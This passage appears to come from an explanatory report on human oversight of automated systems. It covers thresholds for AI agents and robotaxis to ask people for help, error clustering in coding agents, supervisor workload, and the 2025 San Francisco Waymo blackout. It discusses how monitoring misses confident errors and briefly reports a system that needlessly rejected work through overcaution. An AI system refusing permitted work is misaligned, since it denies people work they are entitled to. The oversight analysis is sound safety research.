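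A change in conditions can also make a system too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on limiting the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, reports that a bound calibrated on short conversations covered 98.8 percent of cases when applied to long ones, instead of the intended 90. As a result, the system rejected work needlessly. Updating the bound during operation brought coverage back to 90.0 percent. A robotaxi company could do the same only if it soon learned which of the car's answers had been right.

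### Errors that never reach a person

All of these triggers can miss an error that the software makes with high confidence. Suppose a car makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and sends the 100 it is least confident about to a person. If 12 of the errors are among those 100, the person never sees the other 8. Even a perfect reviewer could only cut the error rate from 2 percent to 0.8 percent.

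Real data can be worse than this example. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) studies software that judges whether a text is positive or negative about a particular person or organisation. In one dataset, the software was wrong in 42.22 percent of the tenth of cases in which it was least confident, compared with 13.18 percent overall. Low confidence was a good guide to where errors were common, but a reviewer who saw only that tenth would miss about 68 percent of all the errors. In a second dataset, where the corresponding error rates were 33.59 and 7.60 percent, the reviewer would miss about 56 percent.

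The operator can refer more cases, but each additional case is less likely to contain an error and still takes up a worker's time. *JEV-as-a-Judge* points out a related difficulty in comparing systems. A model that is rarely confident makes few confident errors, but people can accept little of its output without review.

Spot checks on unflagged cases would show how common such errors are. In the example, 8 errors remain among 900 unflagged decisions, so a random check of 100 would find about one, usually too late to help in that case. To stop a confident error as it happens, the operator needs a signal independent of the software's confidence, such as a preset limit on speed or distance, a call from a passenger, or a record of recent mistakes.

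### Errors that come in clusters

A recent mistake can be a warning because one error may lead to another. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit can then mislead its next diagnosis. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, describe such clusters with a Hawkes model, in which every incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. They distinguish state incidents, such as a false claim about the project, from action incidents, such as an attempt to open a file at a path that does not exist. Leaving out the effect of human checking, the rate of incidents of type i at time t is:

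λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s)

Here μᵢ is the baseline rate, and the sum runs over every earlier incident, of type j at time s. The function φᵢⱼ is the amount that incident still adds to the rate, which shrinks over time. Suppose the baseline is 0.01 incidents per minute and each incident adds 0.05, an effect that halves every two minutes. The rate is then 0.06 just after an incident and 0.0225 four minutes later. An agent close to the threshold for asking a person could cross it during those minutes even if its next step looked routine.

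Yan and colleagues tested on two sets of records whether the history of incidents improves prediction. AgentLogs contains the work of coding agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They used 163 sessions from five projects and tested their predictions on 78 of them, which contained 52 incidents. ODCV-Bench contains 950 runs of AI agents on tasks with conflicting goals, with 9,017 scored decisions and 270 failures. It does not record the time of each step, so they counted decisions instead of minutes.

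They compared each Hawkes model with a model that had the same context but no incident history. The score was log likelihood, measured in nats, which is higher when a model gives more probability to what happened. On AgentLogs, history improved the prediction of when incidents occurred by 10.0 nats (90 percent interval 3.0 to 17.6), or about 21 percent more likelihood per incident. For timing and type together, the gain was 15.3 nats (6.1 to 25.2). On ODCV-Bench it was 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions (1.9 to 7.0).

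These results are encouraging but tentative. The AgentLogs labels are provisional, and only 23 of the 52 test incidents followed an earlier one in the same session. The researchers had also explored the data before they settled on the larger test set. On their earlier test set of 20 incidents, the gains were smaller and the 95 percent intervals included zero.

Better prediction also does not prove that one error causes the next, because a difficult task could cause both. Recent errors are a warning either way, so the system can still use them to decide when to call someone, but the cause greatly affects what that person can achieve. If errors cause further errors, correcting the first one early prevents others, but if the task is simply hard, the agent will keep making mistakes after the correction.

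Yan and colleagues assume in their simulation that checking does weaken the spread of errors. They trained a controller to decide when a person should take over, how thoroughly to check, and when to hand the work back. It scored better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. When the simulated agent started in control, the person was in charge 46 percent of the time. This fell to 1 percent when the researchers halved the tendency of errors to cluster, and rose to 74 percent when they increased it by half. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 25 percent below the standard level to 25 percent above it reduced the person's share from 76 to 14 percent. All these figures are synthetic, and the simulated supervisor learns of every incident immediately. They show that the best division of work can depend heavily on clustering and cost, but they do not establish what share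 of a real agent's work a person should control.

### A remote-assistance request, step by step

Robotaxi companies do not publish their thresholds for asking. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies it questioned refused to say how often their cars need help. The procedure itself is better known, mainly from the companies' own accounts:

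1. The car's software meets a situation in which it cannot proceed or is unsure how to, and sends a question to a remote worker.
2. The worker looks at the scene and answers, for example by confirming which lane the cones close.
3. The answer travels back, and the software uses or rejects it.
4. If no answer arrives in time, the car uses its fallback.

Waymo reports a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds for workers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 1.5 or 2.5 metres in that time. The delay occurs twice, once when the car sends pictures to the worker and again when the worker sends back an answer.

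According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, May Mobility reported communication delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds between its vehicles and remote workers, with a worst case of 500. Zoox reported a worst case of 333 milliseconds, and Nuro reported a delay of 200. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the worker and 80 to return. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. Research cited by the senator's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance.

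A single limit on network delay for remote drivers and remote assistants would make little sense, because a driver has to steer continuously while an assistant answers a question. If an assistant takes ten seconds to understand the scene and reply, an extra 200 milliseconds on the network adds only 2 percent to the total. The ten seconds are the larger problem, because a pedestrian may have stepped into the road by the time the answer arrives. The car has to check the answer against what its sensors detect at that moment. Zoox told the senator's office that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk.

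That safeguard is convincing when the sensors can detect the conflict, as with a pedestrian, but much less so when the error concerns what the car asked about. If the software could tell which lane was closed, it would not have asked, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

### When no answer comes

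A company has to decide in advance whether the car will proceed, hold its position or stop for good, usually by pulling over, if nobody replies. Without a person, proceeding has an expected cost of pL and stopping costs S, so proceeding is better when p is below S/L. With the earlier figures of $150 and $10,000, that is 1.5 percent. A car with an estimated chance of error of 1.2 percent should call a person if an answer is likely to come quickly, and otherwise proceed. A car with an estimate of 4 percent should pull over.

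Proceeding while waiting for an answer works when the system only needs a person to confirm a choice that is probably right. This keeps traffic moving, but the person can then only veto the choice rather than approve it beforehand, so a company that promised human approval cannot use this option.

Holding keeps open the chance of a good answer. Stopping costs $150, while an answer costs $101 in labour and expected errors, so a car that would otherwise pull over should accept up to $49 of further waiting, or about five minutes if blocking the lane costs $10 a minute. The car should count only the expected remaining wait, because the minutes already lost can't be recovered. A long wait so far may still be a reason to give up, since it suggests that the queue is long or the connection has failed. Holding works badly when many cars do it at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

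Several companies told the senator's office that their cars often respond to a lost or slow connection by reaching a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over. The office objects that this assumes the car can do so without guidance. A car in a junction, or with a lorry beside it, may have no room to pull over.

One remedy is to ask earlier. In the terms of the Simplex architecture, the car should wait for an answer only in a recoverable state, one from which its own software can still bring it to safety. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. To allow ten seconds for an answer without slowing down, it must ask 110 metres before the junction. If it asks at 50 metres, it has only four seconds before it must brake, and it will probably have to wait at the line.

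### From confirming to taking over

The system should match its request to how much the person can do in the time available. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions into six levels by mental effort, which he judges mainly by how much planning they take. His scheme has no separate level for confirming a choice, so the table lists it first. The robotaxi examples are illustrations.

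| Level | What the person does | Example for a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| – | Confirms the system's choice | Agrees that the way is clear at a dark crossing |
| 1 | Interrupts the system or rejects its choice | Holds the car until a group of children has passed |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes the decision | Drives the car past a fallen branch, or picks another lane |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for this case | Marks a lane as closed for the rest of the trip |
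| 4 | Makes a change in order to see its effect | Sends the car down a reopened street to see whether it copes |
| 5 | Changes how the system will handle a future period or type of case | Keeps cars away from a stadium that evening |
| 6 | Influences several connected processes | Diverts twenty cars around a flood without blocking the diversion |

Herrmann puts taking over at only level 2 because he reasons that detailed control can rely on practised routines, while changing a threshold requires the person to foresee its effects. He derived the order from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it. This order may well be wrong for a remote driver, who has to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds and then steer despite a network delay. More effort also doesn't always give the person more influence over the present case. At level 5 the person sets a boundary for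 later cases, which is not run-time intervention.

In Herrmann's account, every intervention is temporary and the system returns to normal afterwards. He cites lorry drivers who switch off an automatic brake assistant when cars merge closely in front of them, and sometimes forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a preset time would remove that danger. A remote worker's instruction to ignore a lane marking should also expire, or the car may keep ignoring markings on later streets.

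Herrmann recommends changing the system permanently if people keep making the same intervention. For example, if workers mark the same lane as closed every morning, the company should correct the car's map so they no longer have to.

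## How many systems can one person supervise?

A robotaxi's request for guidance is useful only if somebody is free to answer it, so a robotaxi company needs to know how many vehicles each person can supervise. Researchers call this fan-out, the number of systems one person can supervise without performance falling below a set standard. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, showed how to estimate it from two measured times.

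### Fan-out

Neglect time, NT, is how long a system can work unattended before its performance falls below the standard. Interaction time, IT, is how long a person then needs to bring it back up. Suppose a drone can fly for 10 minutes on one set of instructions, and a person takes 1 minute to give it new ones. While that drone flies alone, the person can spend 1 minute on each of 10 others, which makes 11 drones in all. In general, a person can attend to NT/IT other systems during one neglect time, so

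fan-out = NT/IT + 1

The formula assumes that exactly one drone needs attention each minute and that the operator never rests. The result also depends on how far off course the operator lets the drones drift. Tolerating more drift lengthens neglect time and raises fan-out, even though neither the drones nor the operator has improved.

Real systems also have to wait for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added a waiting time, WT:

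fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 1 minute, the estimate falls from 11 to 10/2 + 1 = 6. Cummings and Mitchell give three reasons a drone may wait: the person is reorienting after switching from another drone, is busy with a different one, or has not noticed that the drone needs anything.

Reorienting takes up the person's time just as the interaction does, so it makes sense to add that time to IT. The other two causes are harder to include, because the wait for a busy person depends on how many drones that person already has. A drone's specifications are therefore not enough to work out fan-out, which also requires measuring or simulating the waits with a realistic number of drones.

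Waiting also makes a quicker control screen much less helpful than a drone that needs attention less often. Without a wait, halving the interaction time to 30 seconds raises fan-out from 11 to 21. With a 1-minute wait, the same change raises it only from 6 to 7, whereas doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes raises it to 11.

### Experiments with missiles and drones

The best-known evidence on the limit comes from a naval simulation. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and the participants redirected them to urgent targets while handling secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain concluded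 that performance drops markedly once a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time. They noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers who handled 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

The 70 percent threshold lowers the first estimate from 11 drones to 7. If each drone needs 1 minute of a person's time in every 11, a person with 11 drones is busy all the time, and can supervise at most 7 while staying below 70 percent.

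Cummings and Mitchell studied people who each supervised four simulated drones at different levels of automation. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the person vetoed it. Counting the time drones spent waiting for the person lowered estimates of fan-out, the number of drones one person could supervise, by up to 67 percent. Most of the waiting came from people losing track of what was happening. Even at the highest level of automation, where drones should seldom have to wait for a person, the estimate fell by 36 percent. Cummings and Mitchell based these estimates on how people handled four drones and did not directly test larger numbers.

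A busy person also seems slower to notice the next problem. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested 74 people with a simulated mix of unmanned vehicles. The busier the participants were, the longer vehicles waited for their attention. Adding a vehicle therefore takes up some of the supervisor's time and also makes the other vehicles wait longer.

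Busy time is a crude measure of workload, because a minute of hard thinking counts the same as a minute of routine typing. Missile operators also do a different job from robotaxi workers, so 70 percent is only a rule of thumb for remote assistance. But queueing theory gives a separate reason to leave some slack. If requests reach one person at random, and the time to answer them also varies at random, the average wait is

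answer time × ρ/(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of time the person is busy. With 30-second answers, the average wait is 30 seconds when the person is busy half the time, 70 seconds at 70 percent and four and a half minutes at 90 percent. A supervisor can be overloaded long before every minute is full.

### Sharing the requests

Waymo keeps its remote workers in a pool rather than assigning each one a set of cars, according to the company's reply to Senator Markey. The reply is published in the same file as Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), a similar reply from a self-driving lorry company. Each request goes to any available worker certified for that kind of question. The exchange typically lasts a few seconds, and the worker then returns to the pool.

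In February 2026 Waymo reported about 70 of these workers on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles for each worker. This ratio is not a measured fan-out, because the fleet figure is not a count of cars on the road at once, and the 70 workers include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police. We also can't tell from the ratio how close the workers were to their limit.

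The ratio of 43 cars per worker is also out of date. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 in October 2026 and cites a news report for the plan in its title. At the same ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 workers on duty. Waymo expects its staffing to change as its software improves, and told the senator that requests per mile had already fallen materially.

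The companies keep their request rates secret, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose all 3,000 cars are driving, each sends one request every 30 minutes, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The cars then send 100 requests a minute, which keep 50 workers busy on average. If 70 workers are on duty, each is busy about 71 percent of the time.

Suppose each of the 70 workers looks after 43 particular cars. Sometimes three of those cars will request help at once while the worker at the next desk has nothing to do. Under the same assumptions of random requests and answer times, about two-thirds of requests would have to wait, and the average wait would be almost a minute. If the 70 workers instead shared all the requests, with the same total work, fewer than one request in a hundred would have to wait, because a wait occurs only when everybody is busy.

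Pooling works here because the cars need help for unrelated reasons. One car meets roadworks while another meets a parked lorry, so fewer requests from some cars usually offset a surge from others. With an average of 100 requests a minute, the number typically varies by only about 10, the square root of 100. The workers can answer 140 a minute, so they have plenty of spare capacity.

A power cut causes many cars to request help at the same time. If requests double from 100 to 200 a minute, the workers still answer 140 and the queue grows by 60 a minute. If the cars requested help independently, a chance rise that large would be ten times the typical variation and would practically never happen. A company that planned its staffing from ordinary days would therefore see no need to prepare for it.

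The queue in the example levels off at about 830 cars because a waiting car sends no new requests. Each car waits about six minutes, and most of the queue forms within half an hour. The result could be worse on real streets, where stopped cars obstruct others, which may then need help too.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, some traffic signals went dark as early as noon, but the company's cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. Waymo said it began returning cars to its depots at about 3 p.m. only because its own facilities were losing power.

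At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars stopped at dark junctions while they waited. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

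Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Confirming every crossing, at 30 seconds each, would have kept about 10 workers busy if the crossings had been spread evenly from noon to 6 p.m., which would have been manageable. If all the crossings had fallen within one hour, confirming them would have taken about 58 workers, most of a pool the size of the one Waymo reported in February. The same workers also had to serve cars in other cities. Waymo describes a concentrated spike in requests but has not published how many there were or how long the answers took.

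In its filing, Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages between noon and 11 p.m. The regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. Reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, including one by SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, therefore mistake the number of stoppages for the number of cars.

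More than 96 percent of these stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the rest, at least 63 cases by SFCTA's count. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so it overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals. But each stop counts once, whether it lasted two minutes or an hour, and at a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic.

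According to SFCTA, at least three stopped Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The city's emergency staff then faced a second queue when they tried to alert Waymo. The Voice of San Francisco reports testimony that they called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The people who knew which cars were blocking an ambulance or a fire engine therefore had trouble reaching the company that could move those cars.

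Overload may not have been the only cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. Soon after the event, Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars may have lost their connection or rejected the advice they received. He also suspected a weakness he had seen across the industry, where companies are poor at sorting and assigning requests that exceed their capacity. This could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of workers alone would cause. Waymo has since confirmed the overload, and its filing does not mention a loss of connection.

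People disagree about when Waymo should have stopped. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems, and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo's managers said at the hearing that they did not cancel trips at once because their protocol is to get riders to their destinations, and because the utility's forecasts for restoring power had been too optimistic. Both are understandable reasons to wait at 3 p.m., but they are much weaker after 5 p.m., when the company's own queue was growing. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, also testified that problems with the cars began almost immediately, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's claim that the first few hours went smoothly.

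Since then, Waymo has set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It also tells its cars when a region has lost power. A Waymo manager quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) said that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. SFCTA reports that Waymo has also set up a kind of triage for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training. The company would not tell the city when it would increase its capacity to respond.

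### Ways to handle a surge

The table shows how different responses would at first change the queue in the earlier invented surge of 200 requests a minute. The figures are based on answers still taking 30 seconds, although they may well take longer when the streets are jammed.

| Response | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Change in the queue per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with 70 workers | 200 | 140 | +60 |
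| Bring in 30 more workers | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Answer urgent requests first | 200 | 140 | +60, but urgent cars wait less |
| Make one decision that covers half the requests | 100 | 140 | −40 |
| Let cars settle half the questions alone | 100 | 140 | −40 |
| Withdraw half the cars | 100 | 140 | −40 |

Spare staff preserve human judgement in every case, but they are expensive. Thirty extra workers would only stop the queue from growing, and they would have no slack. To keep everyone below 70 percent busy, the company would need about 143 workers, twice its normal number, and on most days half of them would have little to do. A fivefold surge would overwhelm even that many. On-call staff cost less but take time to arrive, and in the example most of the queue has formed within half an hour. Moving work between cities helps only if the other cities are quiet, and it can spread the delay to cars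 far from the blackout.

Prioritising can prevent the worst harm, even though it cannot clear the queue. If 600 cars are waiting and the workers answer them in order of arrival, a car that has just blocked an ambulance waits more than four minutes. If that car goes to the front, a worker should be free to answer it within a second or so, and the others wait slightly longer. The ordering should also account for how the cars affect one another. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and answering a car at the back of such a line achieves nothing until the one at the front has moved.

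To prioritise well, the company has to know which cases are urgent. City dispatchers know when a fire engine three streets away will soon need a car's lane, which the car cannot determine even if it detects the siren. This is why the 53 minutes on hold mattered so much. If the hotline shares its staff with ordinary requests, or jams at the same moment, the company lacks the most important information for deciding which cases to handle first.

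A batch decision lets one person answer a question for many cars at once. Instead of confirming 200 crossings separately, a worker could establish that a whole district has lost power and instruct the cars there to treat every dark signal as a four-way stop. The danger is that one mistake then affects every crossing. With a human error rate of 1 percent, 200 independent answers would contain two wrong ones on average. A single decision for all 200 crossings has the same average, but it carries a 1 percent chance of being wrong at all of them. The company can reduce this risk by having a second person check the decision, which takes a minute or two and happens only once, not at every crossing.

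Such a decision also applies to crossings that no car has reached yet, where it works as a preset boundary. It cannot account for conditions at a particular junction, such as a police officer directing traffic or a lorry hiding the cross street. It should therefore expire when the power returns, and cars should still be able to request help with anything other than the dead signal.

Systems with wider autonomy send fewer requests. In the earlier cost example, asking was never the cheapest option once workers were rushed and answers were slow. An operator could therefore raise the threshold for asking as the queue grows.

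Waymo's instruction to cross dark signals without confirmation combines a batch decision with wider autonomy. The 7,000 crossings suggest that its cars can usually manage, but Waymo has not said how many of those crossings a person had confirmed first, or how many confirmations prevented a mistake. If workers almost always agreed with the car, removing the confirmation step loses very little, but if they caught an error at one crossing in 200, removing it would have let through up to 35 errors in 7,000 crossings.

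If a car's request for help goes unanswered, the usual fallback is to pull over. This is less dependable during a surge of requests, because there may not be enough kerb space for hundreds of cars at once.

Early withdrawal avoids that problem by removing cars before they need help. In the example, each car sends a request every 15 minutes during the surge, so 70 workers can just keep up with 2,100 cars and comfortably serve about 1,500. To get down to 1,500, the operator would have to withdraw half the fleet. Cars that stop taking new passengers still have to finish their trips, and they need clear roads to reach a depot, so the longer the operator waits, the slower and less effective withdrawal becomes.

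An operator can make the reduction gradual. In its own letter to the senator, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox said that it monitors in real time how busy its remote workers are. If necessary, it brings in more of them, transfers sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. This links fleet size to the capacity to supervise it, although Zoox did not disclose how busy workers must be before it acts.

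Withdrawing cars early on a false alarm deprives people of rides, which they may need most when the trains have stopped, as one San Francisco resident did on the day of the blackout. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked during smaller outages, so clearing the streets after every failed signal would have interrupted service needlessly then. The state of the request queue is a better trigger. If requests have exceeded answers for several minutes and share one cause, the operator can immediately stop accepting new trips in that district, which is easy to reverse, and recall the remaining cars only if the queue keeps growing.

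## Can a supervisor notice a problem and act in time?

Withdrawing cars leaves each supervisor with fewer vehicles, but a person in charge of only one can still respond too late. The person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the machine then needs time to respond. The intervention works only if

time to notice + understand + decide + act ≤ time available − time the machine needs

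Suppose a self-driving car with a test driver behind the wheel is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a broken-down lorry 60 metres away. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so the driver must brake within the next 50 metres, or 5 seconds. If the driver takes 1 second to notice that the car isn't slowing, 1.5 to understand why, 0.5 to decide and 0.5 to press the pedal, the car stops 15 metres short of the lorry. If the driver first spends 2 seconds looking at a phone, the total is 5.5 seconds and the car hits the lorry at about 7 metres per second.

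Designers can shorten some of these stages. When a robotaxi sends a question, the remote worker no longer has to notice most of the problem unaided. Pilots have little to decide when they receive a collision-avoidance advisory, because a rule requires them to follow it at once. Without such a rule, deciding can take longer than people assume afterwards. After the Hudson River landing in 2009, investigators had pilots try to return to LaGuardia airport in a simulator. Some succeeded by turning back as soon as the engines failed, but the simulated aircraft crashed when the investigators added 35 seconds for assessing the situation and choosing what to do.

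### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for the faint echoes of submarines, and the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a watch should last. The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face one small step each second but occasionally jumped two. Volunteers watched for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump, which happened 12 times each half-hour. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour, 26 percent in the second and 28 percent in the last.

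Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. The jumps were no harder to see in the second hour than in the first. Volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the decline.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Many used to blame boredom, because little happens to keep a watcher alert. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued instead that watching wears people out. People rated such tasks as highly demanding and felt more stressed afterwards, and the speed of blood flow to their brains fell along with their detection rate. *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (Thomson, Besner and Smilek, 2015) proposes that people keep their full mental capacity but gradually lose control over it, so more of it goes to daydreaming.

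The remedy depends on why a supervisor's attention lapses, since an exhausted supervisor needs rest and a bored one needs something to do. But the two explanations are partly compatible, because paying attention to a dull screen takes effort.

A distracted supervisor can still perform well. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings et al., 2013), participants supervised simulated vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. Yet the second-best performer, who scored only 1 percent below the best, was distracted for nearly a third of the session and kept switching his attention back to the task. This strategy works if a problem can safely go unattended until the supervisor next looks, but not if a car is approaching a pedestrian.

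Evidence from workplaces is also less uniform than Mackworth's result. In English breast screening, two readers check each woman's X-rays. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported in 2016 on a trial with almost 1.2 million women. Some second readers went through each batch in reverse order so that the two readers would not reach the same women when least alert. The change did not affect how many cancers they found. This may differ from Mackworth's result because a reader examining one X-ray after another has more to do than someone waiting for an alarm.

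### Measuring workload

Researchers measure workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up, to find out whether a job leaves a supervisor enough capacity to handle a surprise. The most common method is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. They also compare the six items in all 15 possible pairs and choose which item in each pair contributed more to the workload. Each item's weight is the number of times they chose it.

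Suppose a remote worker gives mental demand a rating of 80 out of 100 and a weight of 5, time pressure 70 with a weight of 4, effort 60 with 3, frustration 40 with 2, and performance 30 with 1. Physical demand has a weight of 0, so its rating does not count. The score is (400 + 280 + 180 + 80 + 30)/15, or about 65. A worker could give these ratings after an hour of steady work or after fifty quiet minutes and ten frantic ones, although the worker was probably overloaded only in the second case.

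A secondary task can detect changes in workload during the hour. The worker might press a button at every tone, and slower presses would suggest that the main job leaves less spare capacity. But the extra task adds work, and it may miss the relevant strain. Listening for a tone interferes only slightly with looking at a screen, so a worker whose eyes are fully occupied may still respond promptly to every tone.

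Researchers can also record heart rhythm, pupil size or brain activity continuously without giving the worker anything extra to do. These signals are harder to interpret because pupils widen in dim light as well as during hard thinking, and a racing heart may result from fear or climbing stairs.

A low score on any of these measures does not guarantee that a supervisor is ready. Overload delays responses, as the missile and drone experiments found, but too little work can also harm performance. Young and Stanton argued in *Malleable Attentional Resources Theory* (2002) that a person's mental capacity shrinks when a task demands little, so a driver who has been idle handles a sudden demand less well than one who has been busy. They based this on drivers in a simulator, who got less of a secondary task done per second of looking at it when automation did more of the driving. The drivers may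 have been less motivated, but they would respond poorly to an emergency in either case.

### Situation awareness

Noticing a signal helps a supervisor little unless they know what it means. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending it, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a remote worker might see flashing lights behind a stopped robotaxi, understand that they belong to a fire engine, and predict that it will need the car's lane in ten seconds. If the worker doesn't make that prediction, the car may still be there when the fire engine arrives.

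Researchers can measure this awareness by freezing a simulation and asking people questions, such as where the nearest vehicle is. They can also ask people afterwards how aware they felt, for example with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison, which found that the questions asked during a freeze measured what people knew, while SART ratings were more closely related to their confidence.

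That 2026 paper reports an experiment at Cranfield University in England, in which 18 students and research staff monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. In each trial, up to three other vehicles or drones converged on theirs at 15 metres per second, and participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. They completed three trials of each task with camera screens alone, three with a vibrating vest alone, and three with both. The position of a vibration on the back of the vest indicated a threat's direction, even if the threat came from ahead. In the drone task, the front of the vest also vibrated to indicate height, on the upper chest for a threat from above and on the abdomen for one from below.

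The table shows their average self-ratings. The awareness score is the sum of people's ratings of their understanding and available attention, minus their rating of the situation's demands. The workload score comes from NASA-TLX.

| Display | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
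| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

People felt less aware and more heavily loaded when they monitored the drone than when they monitored the car. The drone task had 14 possible threat positions and the car task had 8, so it is unclear how much of this difference came from flight itself. Both arrangements with the vest raised awareness ratings without significantly changing workload.

The results do not establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the vest alone is sufficient for hazard awareness, because they include no figures for how often participants located the threats correctly or how quickly they answered. Someone who feels three clear taps in the dark may be more confident than someone scanning four camera views, but wrong more often. A sound signalled every encounter and participants had no time limit, so the experiment did not test whether people notice a rare hazard or respond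 to it in time.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why a supervisor may understand an automated process poorly. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to a person. That person is left with the hardest cases but no longer gets the daily practice that built the skill to handle them. For example, a pilot who flies by hand for only ten minutes a month has to take over when the autopilot fails in a storm.

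Operators also lose track of the present state of the process. Bainbridge described plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in response to an alarm has not had this preparation. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

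*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, combined 18 experiments to test whether automation improves ordinary work but makes failures worse. It ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more within one stage of a task or takes over a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. With a higher degree of automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the machine went from analysing information to recommending or choosing an action.

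On that evidence, software that highlights traffic cones for a remote worker is less risky than software that suggests which lane to take. The analysis counted statistically significant results instead of averaging effect sizes, so it indicates the direction of the trade-off but not its size.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the trade-off applies to complex workplaces. Most of the experiments used simplified tasks, while a nuclear control room has trained crews, hundreds of displays and many systems automated to different degrees. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that licensed operators in a realistic plant simulator did not show the predicted losses. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the effect.

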